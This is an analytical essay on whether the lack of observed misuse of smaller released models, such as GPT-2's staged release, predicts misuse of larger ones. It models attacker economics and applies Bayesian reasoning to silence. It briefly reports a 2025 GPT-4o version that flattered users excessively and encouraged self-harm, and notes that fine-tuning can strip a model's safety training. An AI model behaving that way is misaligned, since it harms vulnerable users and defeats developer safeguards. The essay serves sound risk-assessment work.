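# Whether misuse of smaller released AI models predicts misuse of larger ones

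## What a staged release is meant to reveal

Staged release means publishing a series of AI models from weaker to stronger, with time between releases to look for harm. The best-known case is GPT-2, a text-generating program that the American company OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months of 2019. The practice rests on the assumption that what people do and fail to do with a small model helps predict what they would do with a larger one.

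For some kinds of misuse, it is reasonable to assume that misuse of a smaller model predicts misuse of a larger one. If a weak model attracts a little spam, a stronger one will probably attract more. For other kinds the assumption may be badly wrong, because criminals don't use a model that falls just short of what they need any more than one that falls far short. A developer who is reassured by the lack of misuse could then publish a larger model that is capable enough for them.

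### Weights, training and capability

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one node of the model's network acts on another, and people in the field commonly call the whole set "the weights". Publishing a model's weights means putting the file of numbers online, where anyone can download it and run the model on their own machines.

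Developers set these numbers, the model's parameters, through training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive phase, an algorithm runs the model on a large amount of text and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Training compute is the total amount of calculation required, measured in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text.

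Pre-training loss is the average error of those predictions. If the model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next, the error on that token is −ln p, and over a text of N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it).

A lower loss is better. OpenAI reported perplexity, which equals e to the power L and amounts to the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 8.6, where the previous record was 99 and OpenAI put human perplexity at 1 to 2. The improvement over the previous record corresponds to a fall in loss from about 4.6 to about 2.2. These numbers are useful for comparing models, but nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model will write a phishing email that works.

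Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it writes reviews for a given star rating and product category. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples is also enough to undo a model's safety training. The admission is notable because the paper's co-authors include staff of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models.

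The last term is elicitation, the effort people put into drawing out a model's capabilities through better prompts, added tools or fine-tuning. Measured capability depends heavily on it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite work in which fine-tuning on a few examples and repeated rounds of reasoning raised a model's capabilities well beyond what its developer had advertised. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that models with published weights should be judged by the capability a well-resourced outsider could elicit. If outsiders need months to learn how to get the best out of a small model, a lack of observed misuse in the first weeks after its release is weak evidence even about that model.

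### Why start with a weaker model

A developer can withdraw a model version that it hosts on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights and over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot withdraw that model. Removing the file from a hosting site hinders casual users, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but anyone who kept a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere.

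Publishing a model also prevents the developer from seeing what users do with it, because downloaded copies run on the users' own machines. By contrast, requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, where staff can look for abuse and close accounts.

When a decision can't be reversed, it makes sense to try a less dangerous version first. OpenAI had two reasons for doing this with GPT-2 in 2019. First, it hoped that holding back the larger models would "buy time", as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) puts it, for researchers to test for bias, for defenders to prepare and for the public to get used to machine-written text. Second, it planned to use findings from the smaller models to help decide what to do with the larger ones, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

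Defenders can use a nine-month delay even if the small model is no guide to the large one. The evidence gathered during the delay is useful only if the small model's record of misuse predicts the large one's, which is disputed. OpenAI never relied on that record alone. When it released the second size, it also weighed how easily people could get coherent text from each model, how soon others might build an equivalent, and what experts inferred about uses that nobody could observe.

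### Two practices under one name

In 2019, OpenAI defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The models in the family differ in capability, and the public gets the weaker ones first.

Much of the later literature uses the same term for something else, namely the opening of a single finished model to more and more people. The drift followed a change in how models reached the public. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, GPT-2's far stronger successor, only through an API, an interface by which customers send requests to a model on the company's own servers. It explained at the time, as OpenAI (2024) recalled in a comment to the US government, that it could not foresee how people would use the model and preferred to broaden access over time. Three years later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put both practices under one heading, "gradual/staged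 release". Her examples were GPT-2, with its four sizes, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer offered a hosted version before the weights. (The weights leaked after 12 days.)

More recent definitions of staged release often leave out the family of models. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines it as giving trusted partners or the public access to a model through an API, looking for dangerous features, and then publishing the weights of that same model. Bengio and colleagues define it as release to progressively larger groups. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that received OpenAI's comment, uses the term for the gradual release of information and components.

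Z.ai widened access to GLM-5.3 in stages. It announced the model on August 14, 2026 and published the weights on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Between those dates, according to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, and then broader access followed. Thinking Machines, an American developer, sets out a similar sequence as company policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from limited API access to monitored general access to open weights. It acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one step to the next.

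These practices require the developer to guess different things. A developer that gradually widens access to one model can watch how people use the model it intends to publish, but has to guess how they will behave once the monitoring stops and they can fine-tune it freely. Publishing a weaker model first gives users that freedom from the start, but the developer then has to extrapolate from their behavior to what people would do with a more capable model. Only the second guess is at issue here, so "staged release" keeps its 2019 meaning below, and a "stage" is one model in the series together with the period of observation that follows its release.

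### The inference in three links

OpenAI described its own reasoning about GPT-2 in a single sentence of the 2024 comment. It had seen no significant misuse, and "this gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights". Getting from the observation to the decision takes three links:

1. Size to capability: the larger model is more capable than the smaller one by an amount the developer can anticipate.
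2. Capability to usefulness: a given gain in capability makes the model more useful for a given misuse, again by an amount the developer can anticipate.
3. Usefulness to observed harm: if a model is useful for a misuse, people will misuse it, and the developer will find out.

A developer who sees no harm from a small model and uses that to forecast harm from a larger one has to reason in two directions. For the small model, the developer infers from the lack of observed harm that it was probably of little use to criminals, and from this that its capability is below what they need. For the large model, the developer reasons from parameters to capability, then to usefulness, then to harm. An error at any step makes the forecast unreliable, and a step that holds for the small model can still fail for the large one.

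A model can become more capable without becoming larger, as GLM-5.3 shows. Z.ai kept the base model of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and changed the later training, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The score on CyberGym, which tests whether it can find flaws, rose only from 77.2 to 84.5. These are Z.ai's own figures, which KIberblick took from the model's documentation. Anthropic, an American competitor that keeps its weights private and has argued that GLM-5.3's open weights are a danger, found a smaller improvement. On its internal benchmark for hijacking a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent of the tasks and GLM-5.2 on none, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China,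 open AI debate back in focus*. Anyone who judged the two models by parameter count would have expected no improvement, and a single score for capability would not have been a much better guide, because the gains were so uneven.

A model can become more capable without becoming much more useful for phishing, which is sending deceptive messages to get people's passwords. The largest GPT-2 produced coherent text more easily than the smaller ones. Even so, when OpenAI published it, Solaiman and colleagues judged that it was still difficult to get convincing template messages from it consistently without significant human oversight. A phisher who must read and repair every message gains little over one who writes a good template and copies it ten thousand times. Capability can therefore rise from stage to stage with little effect on phishing, until a modest further gain in quality removes the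 need to check the messages and makes the model much more useful to phishers.

That happens at the usefulness threshold, the level of capability above which a model serves a given misuse better than the means the attacker already has. The threshold changes when the attacker's alternatives change. Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling, including versions it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk, in part because models at least as strong in the dangerous fields were already available for download. By that reasoning, a model can be quite capable and still provide no uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the means they had without it.

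**Usefulness to observed harm.** The clearest example involves hosted models. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it sells hosted access, but the argument is sound. The models would have been just as useful to the hackers, and OpenAI would have had no logs of their activity.

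The people monitoring GPT-2 for misuse faced this problem from the start. They read public forums, which provide evidence about the sort of people who discuss their plans in public. They found some talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that this did not rule out work by sophisticated criminal groups or states, which are harder to watch.

### Which evidence bears on which link

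Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, mainly show how capability changes with model size. Researchers can run them on dozens of models, fit curves to the results and check whether the small models' scores would have predicted the large models' scores. But some abilities may be missing from every small model tested, and Casper and colleagues think the field still lacks a practically useful theory of how abilities emerge.

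Benchmarks are much less informative about usefulness. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Tests of the harmful tasks themselves give a better indication, particularly when researchers repeat them on successive generations of models. Uplift studies are better still. They compare people who attempt a task with a model to people who attempt it with, say, only the internet.

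Measuring harm requires records of actual misuse, and these are patchy. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and severe AI-related harms are is limited for most risks. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable hosted models and the modified versions that people post publicly, but they accept that these signals do not fully show how the models are used.

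None of this evidence can settle the question for misuse in general, because how useful a given level of capability is depends so much on the type of misuse. A spammer can make money even when nearly every message fails, while someone attempting a long series of technical steps may gain nothing until the last one works.

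## Misuse that pays at low quality and misuse that does not

Suppose an attacker makes N attempts. Each attempt costs c, a fraction q of them succeed, and each success is worth V. The attacker's profit is

N(qV − c),

which is positive whenever q is greater than c/V. N has no effect on that condition. More attempts make a paying scheme pay more and a losing scheme lose more.

The ratio c/V, the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success, can be tiny. If sending a million messages costs $50 and one sale brings in $50, a spammer breaks even when one message in a million leads to a sale. Spam is an example of volume-driven misuse, which is profitable even when most outputs fail, because each failed attempt costs little. Quality-gated misuse is worthwhile only when the output, or a whole chain of steps, is good enough.

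### Cheap attempts

Economists of online crime use the same condition in a slightly different form. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, assumed that only a fraction d of the population would yield anything if attacked. Attacking everyone then pays only if d > C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a success. (Setting V = G + C gives the threshold c/V.) If one person in a hundred is a viable victim, the net gain from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

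Herley treated spam as the case where C is close to zero, so that almost any number of victims is enough to make a profit. In the later *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, he argued that no attack is quite free, because spam that cost nothing would overwhelm all other traffic. He also counted the cost of turning a successful attack into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need recruits, known as mules, to receive the money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. In his view, the supply of mules limits the password-stealing business, rather than the supply of passwords. A language model that wrote better phishing emails would do little for a gang that was short of mules.

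A frightening attack that would work on one person may still not pay on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog. This may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

A misuse makes money once its success rate exceeds the break-even rate c/V. The usefulness threshold is usually higher, because the attacker often has another way of doing the same thing. For example, a seller who buys fake reviews might pay a writer $1 for each one. If 80 per cent get past the website's filter and each of those is worth $2, the seller makes an average of 60 cents a review. If a model's reviews cost one cent each, they break even when 0.5 per cent get past the filter. But if the seller posts the same number of reviews as before, the model is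 more profitable than the writer only above about 30 per cent. If the seller can post ten times as many, 3.5 per cent is enough. How good the model has to be depends heavily on how far the attacker can increase the number of attempts.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) does a similar calculation with real prices. Musser estimated from press reports on Russian propaganda operations that writers earned roughly $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average cost of 44 cents a post. A post from a model cost about one cent. At those prices, an operation that spent $10,000 on setting up a model would recover the money after about 23,000 posts. These figures cover only the writing. Running a network of fake accounts may cost more than the writing, and a model that writes posts doesn't necessarily make the accounts cheaper.

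### When a person checks the output

Many harmful uses of text, from phishing to fraudulent essays, need good writers, who are scarce or expensive. A model can ease that shortage long before it can replace the writers, if someone can read a draft faster than they could write one.

Let q now be the fraction of drafts that are usable. A person who discards the bad ones has to read 1/q drafts on average to find a good one. If reading takes time r and writing takes time w, the model saves time when r/q < w, or

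q > r/w.

If a person takes 2 minutes to read a draft and 30 minutes to write one, using the model saves time only when more than 1 in 15 drafts, or just under 7 per cent, are usable. At exactly that rate, the person reads fifteen drafts on average, which takes the same half hour. If half the drafts are usable, the job takes four minutes on average.

Short posts have a higher threshold because people can write them quickly. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) puts it at 20 per cent usable posts for someone who can read five posts in the time it takes to write one. Musser assumed that checking was between two and ten times as fast as writing and found an average threshold of 25 per cent. That range relies on studies of programmers accepting suggested code, which are weak evidence about propagandists. But even if checking is only twice as fast as writing,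 the threshold is about one usable post in two. Musser estimated that if three posts in four were usable, a propagandist would save about two-thirds of the cost of writing, or some $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts.

Screening limits output, however, because an operator can post only what its screeners have time to read. If bad posts do damage, the operator needs a much better model before it can stop screening. A fake account that writes sensibly 99 per cent of the time still needs supervision if one burst of nonsense would expose it. For the same kind of propaganda, a model may therefore need to be far better to run unsupervised than to start saving labour.

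The rule also assumes that the reader can recognize a good draft. A propagandist can, but a person with no scientific training cannot tell by reading whether a laboratory procedure is sound or merely plausible, and may have to try it to find out. If so, checking drafts takes longer than any other part of the job, and generating more of them doesn't help.

### Chains of steps

Some tasks have many steps that must all succeed. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. The table shows this probability for 20 steps. The last column allows one retry of each failed step, which raises the success rate of a step from p to 1 − (1 − p)².

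| Success rate of each step | Whole task, no retries | Whole task, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 99.8% |

Without retries, going from 80 to 90 per cent on each step makes success on the whole task about ten times as likely. Someone who measured the steps would see steady progress from one model to the next. Someone who watched only for completed tasks would see almost nothing at 80 per cent and a good deal at 95. (Benchmarks that give credit only for an answer that is right in every part produce the same kind of curve.)

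There is some evidence that AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, fail in roughly this way. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete by how long the same tasks take people. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. If the chance of failure is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

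High reliability is then possible only on much shorter tasks. Ord calculated that the tasks an agent can do 90 per cent of the time are about a seventh as long as those it can do half the time, and that for 99 per cent they are about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, reached 50 per cent on tasks of 59 minutes, so Ord's formula implies that it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of less than a minute. The formula may overstate these lengths. It predicts that the 80 per cent length should be a third of the 50 per cent length, but Kwa and colleagues at METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be between a sixth and a quarter.

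People seemed to do better on long tasks than the formula predicted. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. The formula would then imply a success rate of about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he allowed that the effect could come from pooling people of different ability.

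The same ambiguity affects the results for AI. Ord has since concluded that the agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curves cannot show this. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the pooled failure rate will appear to fall even when the rate within each task is constant. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In a later release of METR's data, the result also depended on how METR had obtained the human times. p^n is best treated as a baseline that explains why small error rates lead to frequent failure on long tasks, not as a way to predict the exact capability at which a particular crime becomes feasible.

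### Retries, repairs and costly failures

The threshold looks much less sharp in the last column of the table. With one retry per step, a model that gets 80 per cent of steps right goes from almost never finishing to finishing nearly half the time.

For that to happen, the attacker has to notice which step failed. If the failure shows only at the end, they must restart the whole task, and at 80 per cent success per step they would need about 87 full attempts on average to succeed once. Kwa and colleagues found that newer agents were markedly better at adapting to their mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat actions that didn't work. But the newer agents still struggled without clear feedback, which is also when an attacker would have the most trouble locating the error.

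Retries also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83 per cent of the sets of runs. If the runs were independent, we would expect about 60 per cent. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge will usually lack it on the second try too, so the last column is closer to a best case.

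Having an expert do some of the steps is a more reliable remedy. If the expert does 15 of the 20 steps without error, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time on each step has a 33 per cent chance of completing the other five. But someone who can do 15 steps of a difficult task can probably do all 20, so the model mostly saves them time.

A failed attempt can also cost more than the effort that went into it. The attacker may lose access to a system, reveal their methods or go to prison. If each failure carries an additional loss L, the expected profit per attempt is qV − c − (1 − q)L, and the attempt pays only if

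q > (c + L)/(V + L).

When L is zero, this is c/V again. When the loss equals the gain, the attacker needs to succeed at least half the time, however little an attempt costs, and when the loss is nine times the gain, at least 90 per cent of the time.

Even ordinary costs can have this effect on an attacker with little money. Herley considered attacks that cost $20 each and succeed once in a thousand times. An attacker with $10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before finding a single victim. The scheme might still be profitable on average for someone who could keep going, but an attacker who runs out has no good way of knowing whether the plan was bad or the luck was. Attackers with little money therefore need a success rate higher than c/V.

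### From spam to biological misuse

Spam and fake reviews are among the most volume-driven kinds of misuse. Each attempt costs almost nothing, the sender doesn't have to screen messages because recipients ignore what doesn't interest them, and a failed message rarely harms the sender. When Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse of GPT-2, they found people discussing "high-volume/low-yield operations like spam and phishing."

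Musser notes that a propaganda campaign meant only to distract can run without human checks, because the quality of single posts hardly matters. Propaganda campaigns can be very large. Data that Twitter released up to the end of 2021 linked about 17 million posts to Serbia and about 5 million to Russia. A campaign that needs consistent characters and a persuasive message is more demanding, and the screening threshold of around 25 per cent is a better guide for that kind of campaign.

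Phishing falls into both categories. A bulk phisher sends everybody the same message and expects nearly all of them to ignore it, while a targeted phisher studies one person and writes for them alone. Herley calls bulk attacks scalable, because doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, and targeted attacks non-scalable. In the earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he argued that targeted attackers reach so many fewer people that they have to find victims of well above average value.

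A language model saves a bulk phisher very little, because one template can be reused for many targets. In targeted phishing, writing and research are a large part of the cost, so a model that did them without supervision could save a great deal. It could also make targeted attacks scalable, because attackers could spend a few cents of computing on people who were never worth an afternoon of research. A developer would learn little about when models could work unsupervised in this way from seeing whether people use a small model for bulk phishing.

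The advance-fee scam in Herley's title involves both kinds of work. The opening email describes an improbable fortune that needs a bank account, and it costs nothing to send. But each reply begins a long correspondence, which wastes the scammer's time if the victim sees through the story. In the collection that Herley examined, 51 per cent of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned some other West African country, although many people recognise the formula at once. Herley argues that scammers want them to recognise it, because an absurd email puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the people worth the scammer's time.

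Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The crude ones may come from beginners who can't afford anything better and mostly fail. Either account could be true of a given scammer. But if Herley is right, a small model that can write a more convincing opening email is useless to scammers who prefer an unconvincing one. A model that could conduct the whole correspondence would help them, because replies would no longer take up their time. It would then be profitable to write a plausible first email and pursue the more sceptical people they now leave alone.

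Breaking into computer networks falls in the middle. It usually takes a chain of steps, which favours better models, but computers give quick feedback and an attacker can practise many of the steps in private. The attacker can retry with little risk until they touch a system that somebody is watching, where a mistake may alert the defenders and end the attempt. An intruder who will accept any poorly defended victim can then move on to the next, so their success depends partly on the number of attempts, but one who wants a particular well-defended network has far fewer chances.

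Biological misuse is at the quality-gated end. The work involves many steps, some of them physical, and feedback is slow. Someone without training can't tell whether the model's advice is good by reading it, and failure may injure them or lead to arrest. The attacker may also not be after money, and c/V is then a poor guide because someone who values success enormously would accept very bad odds. Such a person is limited by the number of attempts they can make. With three attempts at a 20-step task, and no retries within an attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 3 per cent if each step works 80 per cent of the time and about 99 per cent if each works 99 per cent of the time.

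This ordering follows from the arithmetic and from general features of each crime. Experiments on phishing and biology provide a separate check.

### What moves the threshold

The same model can be good enough to help one attacker but not another. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers of GPT-2 into three tiers: people with few skills and resources, people who can program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as those backed by states. Skilled groups can get some use out of a weak model early because they can fix its errors, but they gain the least because they could have managed without it. Beginners have the most to gain, but they can't fix the errors, so they need a model that is right at nearly every step. Early use by experts, even if detected, is therefore a poor guide to when beginners will be able to do the same.

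Tools lower the threshold without any change to the model. A program that tests each step and reports errors lets an attacker make retries that would otherwise be impossible. Solaiman and colleagues worried about a simpler tool, a public interface for producing text in bulk. They compared it to the DeepFakes app and to LOIC, a program for flooding websites with traffic, both of which let people carry out attacks they could never have built themselves. They thought the danger was substantial and its timing hard to predict.

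Defences have the opposite effect. Filters reduce q. Herley suggests that a small charge per message, an old proposal against spam, might also work against other scalable attacks. For the spammer who pays $50 for a million messages, a charge that raised the price to $500 would raise the break-even rate tenfold, to one sale in 100,000 messages. Reducing the share of vulnerable people can have an even larger effect, because the remaining victims are harder to pick out. In one of Herley's examples, a fall from one viable victim in 100,000 people to one in a million cuts successful attacks about a thousandfold.

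Monitoring a hosted model is a defence only while attackers have no good alternative. Musser estimated that the company hosting a model could remove all of a propagandist's savings by detecting about one output in ten, which would cost the propagandist up to $3.5 million over ten million posts. If a model with published weights does the job 90 per cent as well, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost, because the propagandist will switch to that model. Each model a developer publishes remains available to attackers, so the next one helps them further only if it is better than what they already have.

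## What the absence of misuse at one stage implies about the next

When a developer publishes a small model and sees no misuse, the model may be below the usefulness threshold. It may also be past the threshold, with attackers still building their tools or already misusing the model undetected. If misuse had any chance of coming to light, seeing none is some evidence that the model is below the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", which is too strong if taken literally. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much evidence the absence of misuse provides.

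### The sum

Let T be the usefulness threshold for one kind of misuse. The developer doesn't know T, but before the release it assigned a prior probability F(x) to T being below x. The published model has capability L, and s is the chance that the developer would have noticed misuse by now if T were below L. Assume for now that there are no false alarms.

With probability F(L)(1 − s), the model is past the threshold and the developer has noticed nothing. With probability 1 − F(L), the model is below the threshold and there is nothing to notice. Given silence, the chance that the published model is past the threshold is therefore

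P(T < L | silence) = F(L)(1 − s) / (F(L)(1 − s) + 1 − F(L)).

For a stronger model with capability M, we add the chance that T lies between L and M. The denominator is the same, and simplifies to 1 − sF(L):

P(T < M | silence) = (F(M) − sF(L)) / (1 − sF(L)).

Suppose the misuse threshold T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the published model is at 4, and the developer's chance s of noticing misuse once a model is past the threshold is 0.5. In 100 such cases, the published model is past the threshold in 40, and the developer notices misuse in 20 of those. In the 80 cases where the developer notices nothing, the published model is still past the threshold in 20, or 25 per cent. A model at 5 would be past it in another 10, for a total of 30 of the 80, or 37.5 per cent.

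| Chance of being past the threshold | Before release | After silence, s = 0.5 | After silence, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model, at 4 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Next model, at 5 | 50% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Next model, at 7 | 70% | 62.5% | 50% |

Economists use the same reasoning for disasters such as the melting of an ice sheet, which may begin once warming passes some unknown level. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, point out that in earlier models of unknown thresholds, disaster followed as soon as the threshold was crossed. A planner who had seen no disaster could then rule out every threshold below the level already reached, as in the last column of the table. Liski and Salanié add a delay, so the planner can never be quite sure that the current level is safe.

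When s is 0.5, seeing no misuse lowers the estimated chance that the published model is past the threshold by 15 percentage points, but lowers it by only 12.5 points for a model at 5 and 7.5 points for a model at 7. Even if the developer would certainly have noticed any misuse, the model at 7 still has a 50% chance of being past the threshold.

There is a less obvious consequence for the decision to publish. If T is below 4, attackers already have a model that is good enough. The next release makes the misuse worthwhile for the first time only if T lies between the two models. For a step from 4 to 5, the prior chance of that is 10 per cent. After silence it is 12.5 per cent if s is 0.5, and 16.7 per cent if s is 1. For a step from 4 to 7 it rises from 30 per cent to 37.5 or 50. Silence is good news overall, because it makes it more likely that no threshold has been crossed yet, but for the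 same reason it makes it more likely that the next release will be the one to cross it. (This leaves out any extra damage that a stronger model does once it is past the threshold.)

### Why observed harm is stronger evidence

If the developer sees misuse, and there are no false alarms, T must be below L. The models at 5 and 7 are also past the threshold, since a better model can usually do what a worse one did. A hosted model might be an exception if it refused requests that its predecessor accepted. But users can remove refusals from a model with published weights, as Bengio and colleagues note.

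Some reports of misuse are false alarms. In August 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company ESET had found PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model OpenAI had released the same month. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. According to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, PromptLock was a proof of concept from an academic study.

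Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent and s is still 0.5. A report of misuse is then ten times as likely if the model is past the threshold as it is if the model is below. Such a report raises the estimate for the model at 4 from 40 to 87 per cent, whereas the absence of a report lowers it only to 26 per cent. For the absence of a report to be as informative, the developer would have to notice misuse about nine times in ten.

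The developer can also measure the rate of volume-driven misuse. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying publicly reachable servers that ran open models. They could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). Someone could repeat such a count for each new model and look for a trend. If spam from a series of models doubled at each stage, it would be reasonable to forecast that it would double again at the next.

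Quality-gated misuse has a count of zero at every stage below the threshold, so extrapolating from those stages predicts zero misuse at the next one, even if the next model crosses the threshold. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* addresses such a case. Because the event has not happened, the paper offers hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how it may occur, whereas a study of spam could report a rate of misuse.

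A developer who counts both kinds of misuse together loses this distinction. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem in self-driving car logs. When a log recorded that a safety monitor had failed, but not whether it had missed a danger or raised a false alarm, the assessment could be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tried to use the data cautiously. A steady number of misuse reports, nearly all about spam, might likewise reassure a developer about break-ins without good reason.

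### How long to watch

The value of s depends on how long the developer watches. Liski and Salanié assume that once a threshold is crossed, disaster arrives at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it has arrived by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). They also assume that everyone can see it when it does. Misuse is often hidden, so we need to multiply by v, the share of misuse that the developer would notice:

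s = v(1 − e^(−λt)).

The table shows the result for the model at 4 if misuse takes 12 months to appear on average.

| Length of silence | s if all misuse is visible | Chance that the model at 4 is past the threshold | s if half is visible | Chance that the model at 4 is past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.22 | 34% | 0.11 | 37% |
| 9 months | 0.53 | 24% | 0.26 | 33% |
| 24 months | 0.86 | 8% | 0.43 | 27% |
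| No limit | 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 25% |

Three months without reported misuse hardly changes the estimated risk. If half of all misuse is never detected, waiting indefinitely provides only as much evidence as waiting about eight months would if all misuse were detected.

Assuming a constant rate also overstates the evidence from short windows, because it makes misuse as likely on the first day as on any later one. Attackers first have to build something around the model, which Solaiman and colleagues called "a slow process" for GPT-2. If that takes at least four months, s is zero for a three-month window and the estimate stays at 40 per cent.

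PromptLock suggests that skilled people can build a first tool within weeks. Use that outsiders can document seems to take longer to appear. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software security, found that open-weight models tend to match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about 8 months later. But in finding and confirming flaws in real software, the first documented use of an open-weight model lagged the first system by about 10 months at a capable standard and about a year at an expert standard. The review treats these delays as upper bounds, because the models appear to spread faster than the documented uses. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between the lag in release dates, the time people need to get an adequate substitute, and the time until an actual attack. A developer waiting for reports of misuse has to allow for the time until an attack.

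A year without reported misuse is also weaker evidence if the newest model has been out for only part of that year. Suppose a developer published a model at 2 a year ago and a model at 4 three months ago. Attackers have had a year to exploit a threshold below 2, but only three months to exploit one between 2 and 4. With full visibility and the same average delay, the chance that the model at 4 is past the threshold is 28 per cent. The chance would be 20 per cent if the developer had published that model a year ago.

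Waiting can't reveal anything about thresholds above 4. Similarly, in *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025), the manager of a natural resource that collapses if its reserves fall too low learns nothing more about where the tipping point is until reserves reach a new low. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by scaling up a technology, which is riskier because it can be irreversible. A developer who wants to test thresholds between 4 and 5 in public has to publish a model at 5.

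### When the developer overestimates s

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how overestimating the chance of detection can mislead searchers. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later put the chance that the ships would have detected a beacon within range at 0.77. They used the same rule as above to reduce the probability that the wreck lay in the places the ships had covered. But the wreck was in the covered area, and the beacons had apparently failed in the crash. A developer who assumed an s of 0.77 when the true value was zero would lower the estimate for the model at 4 from 40 to 13 per cent, when it should have stayed at 40.

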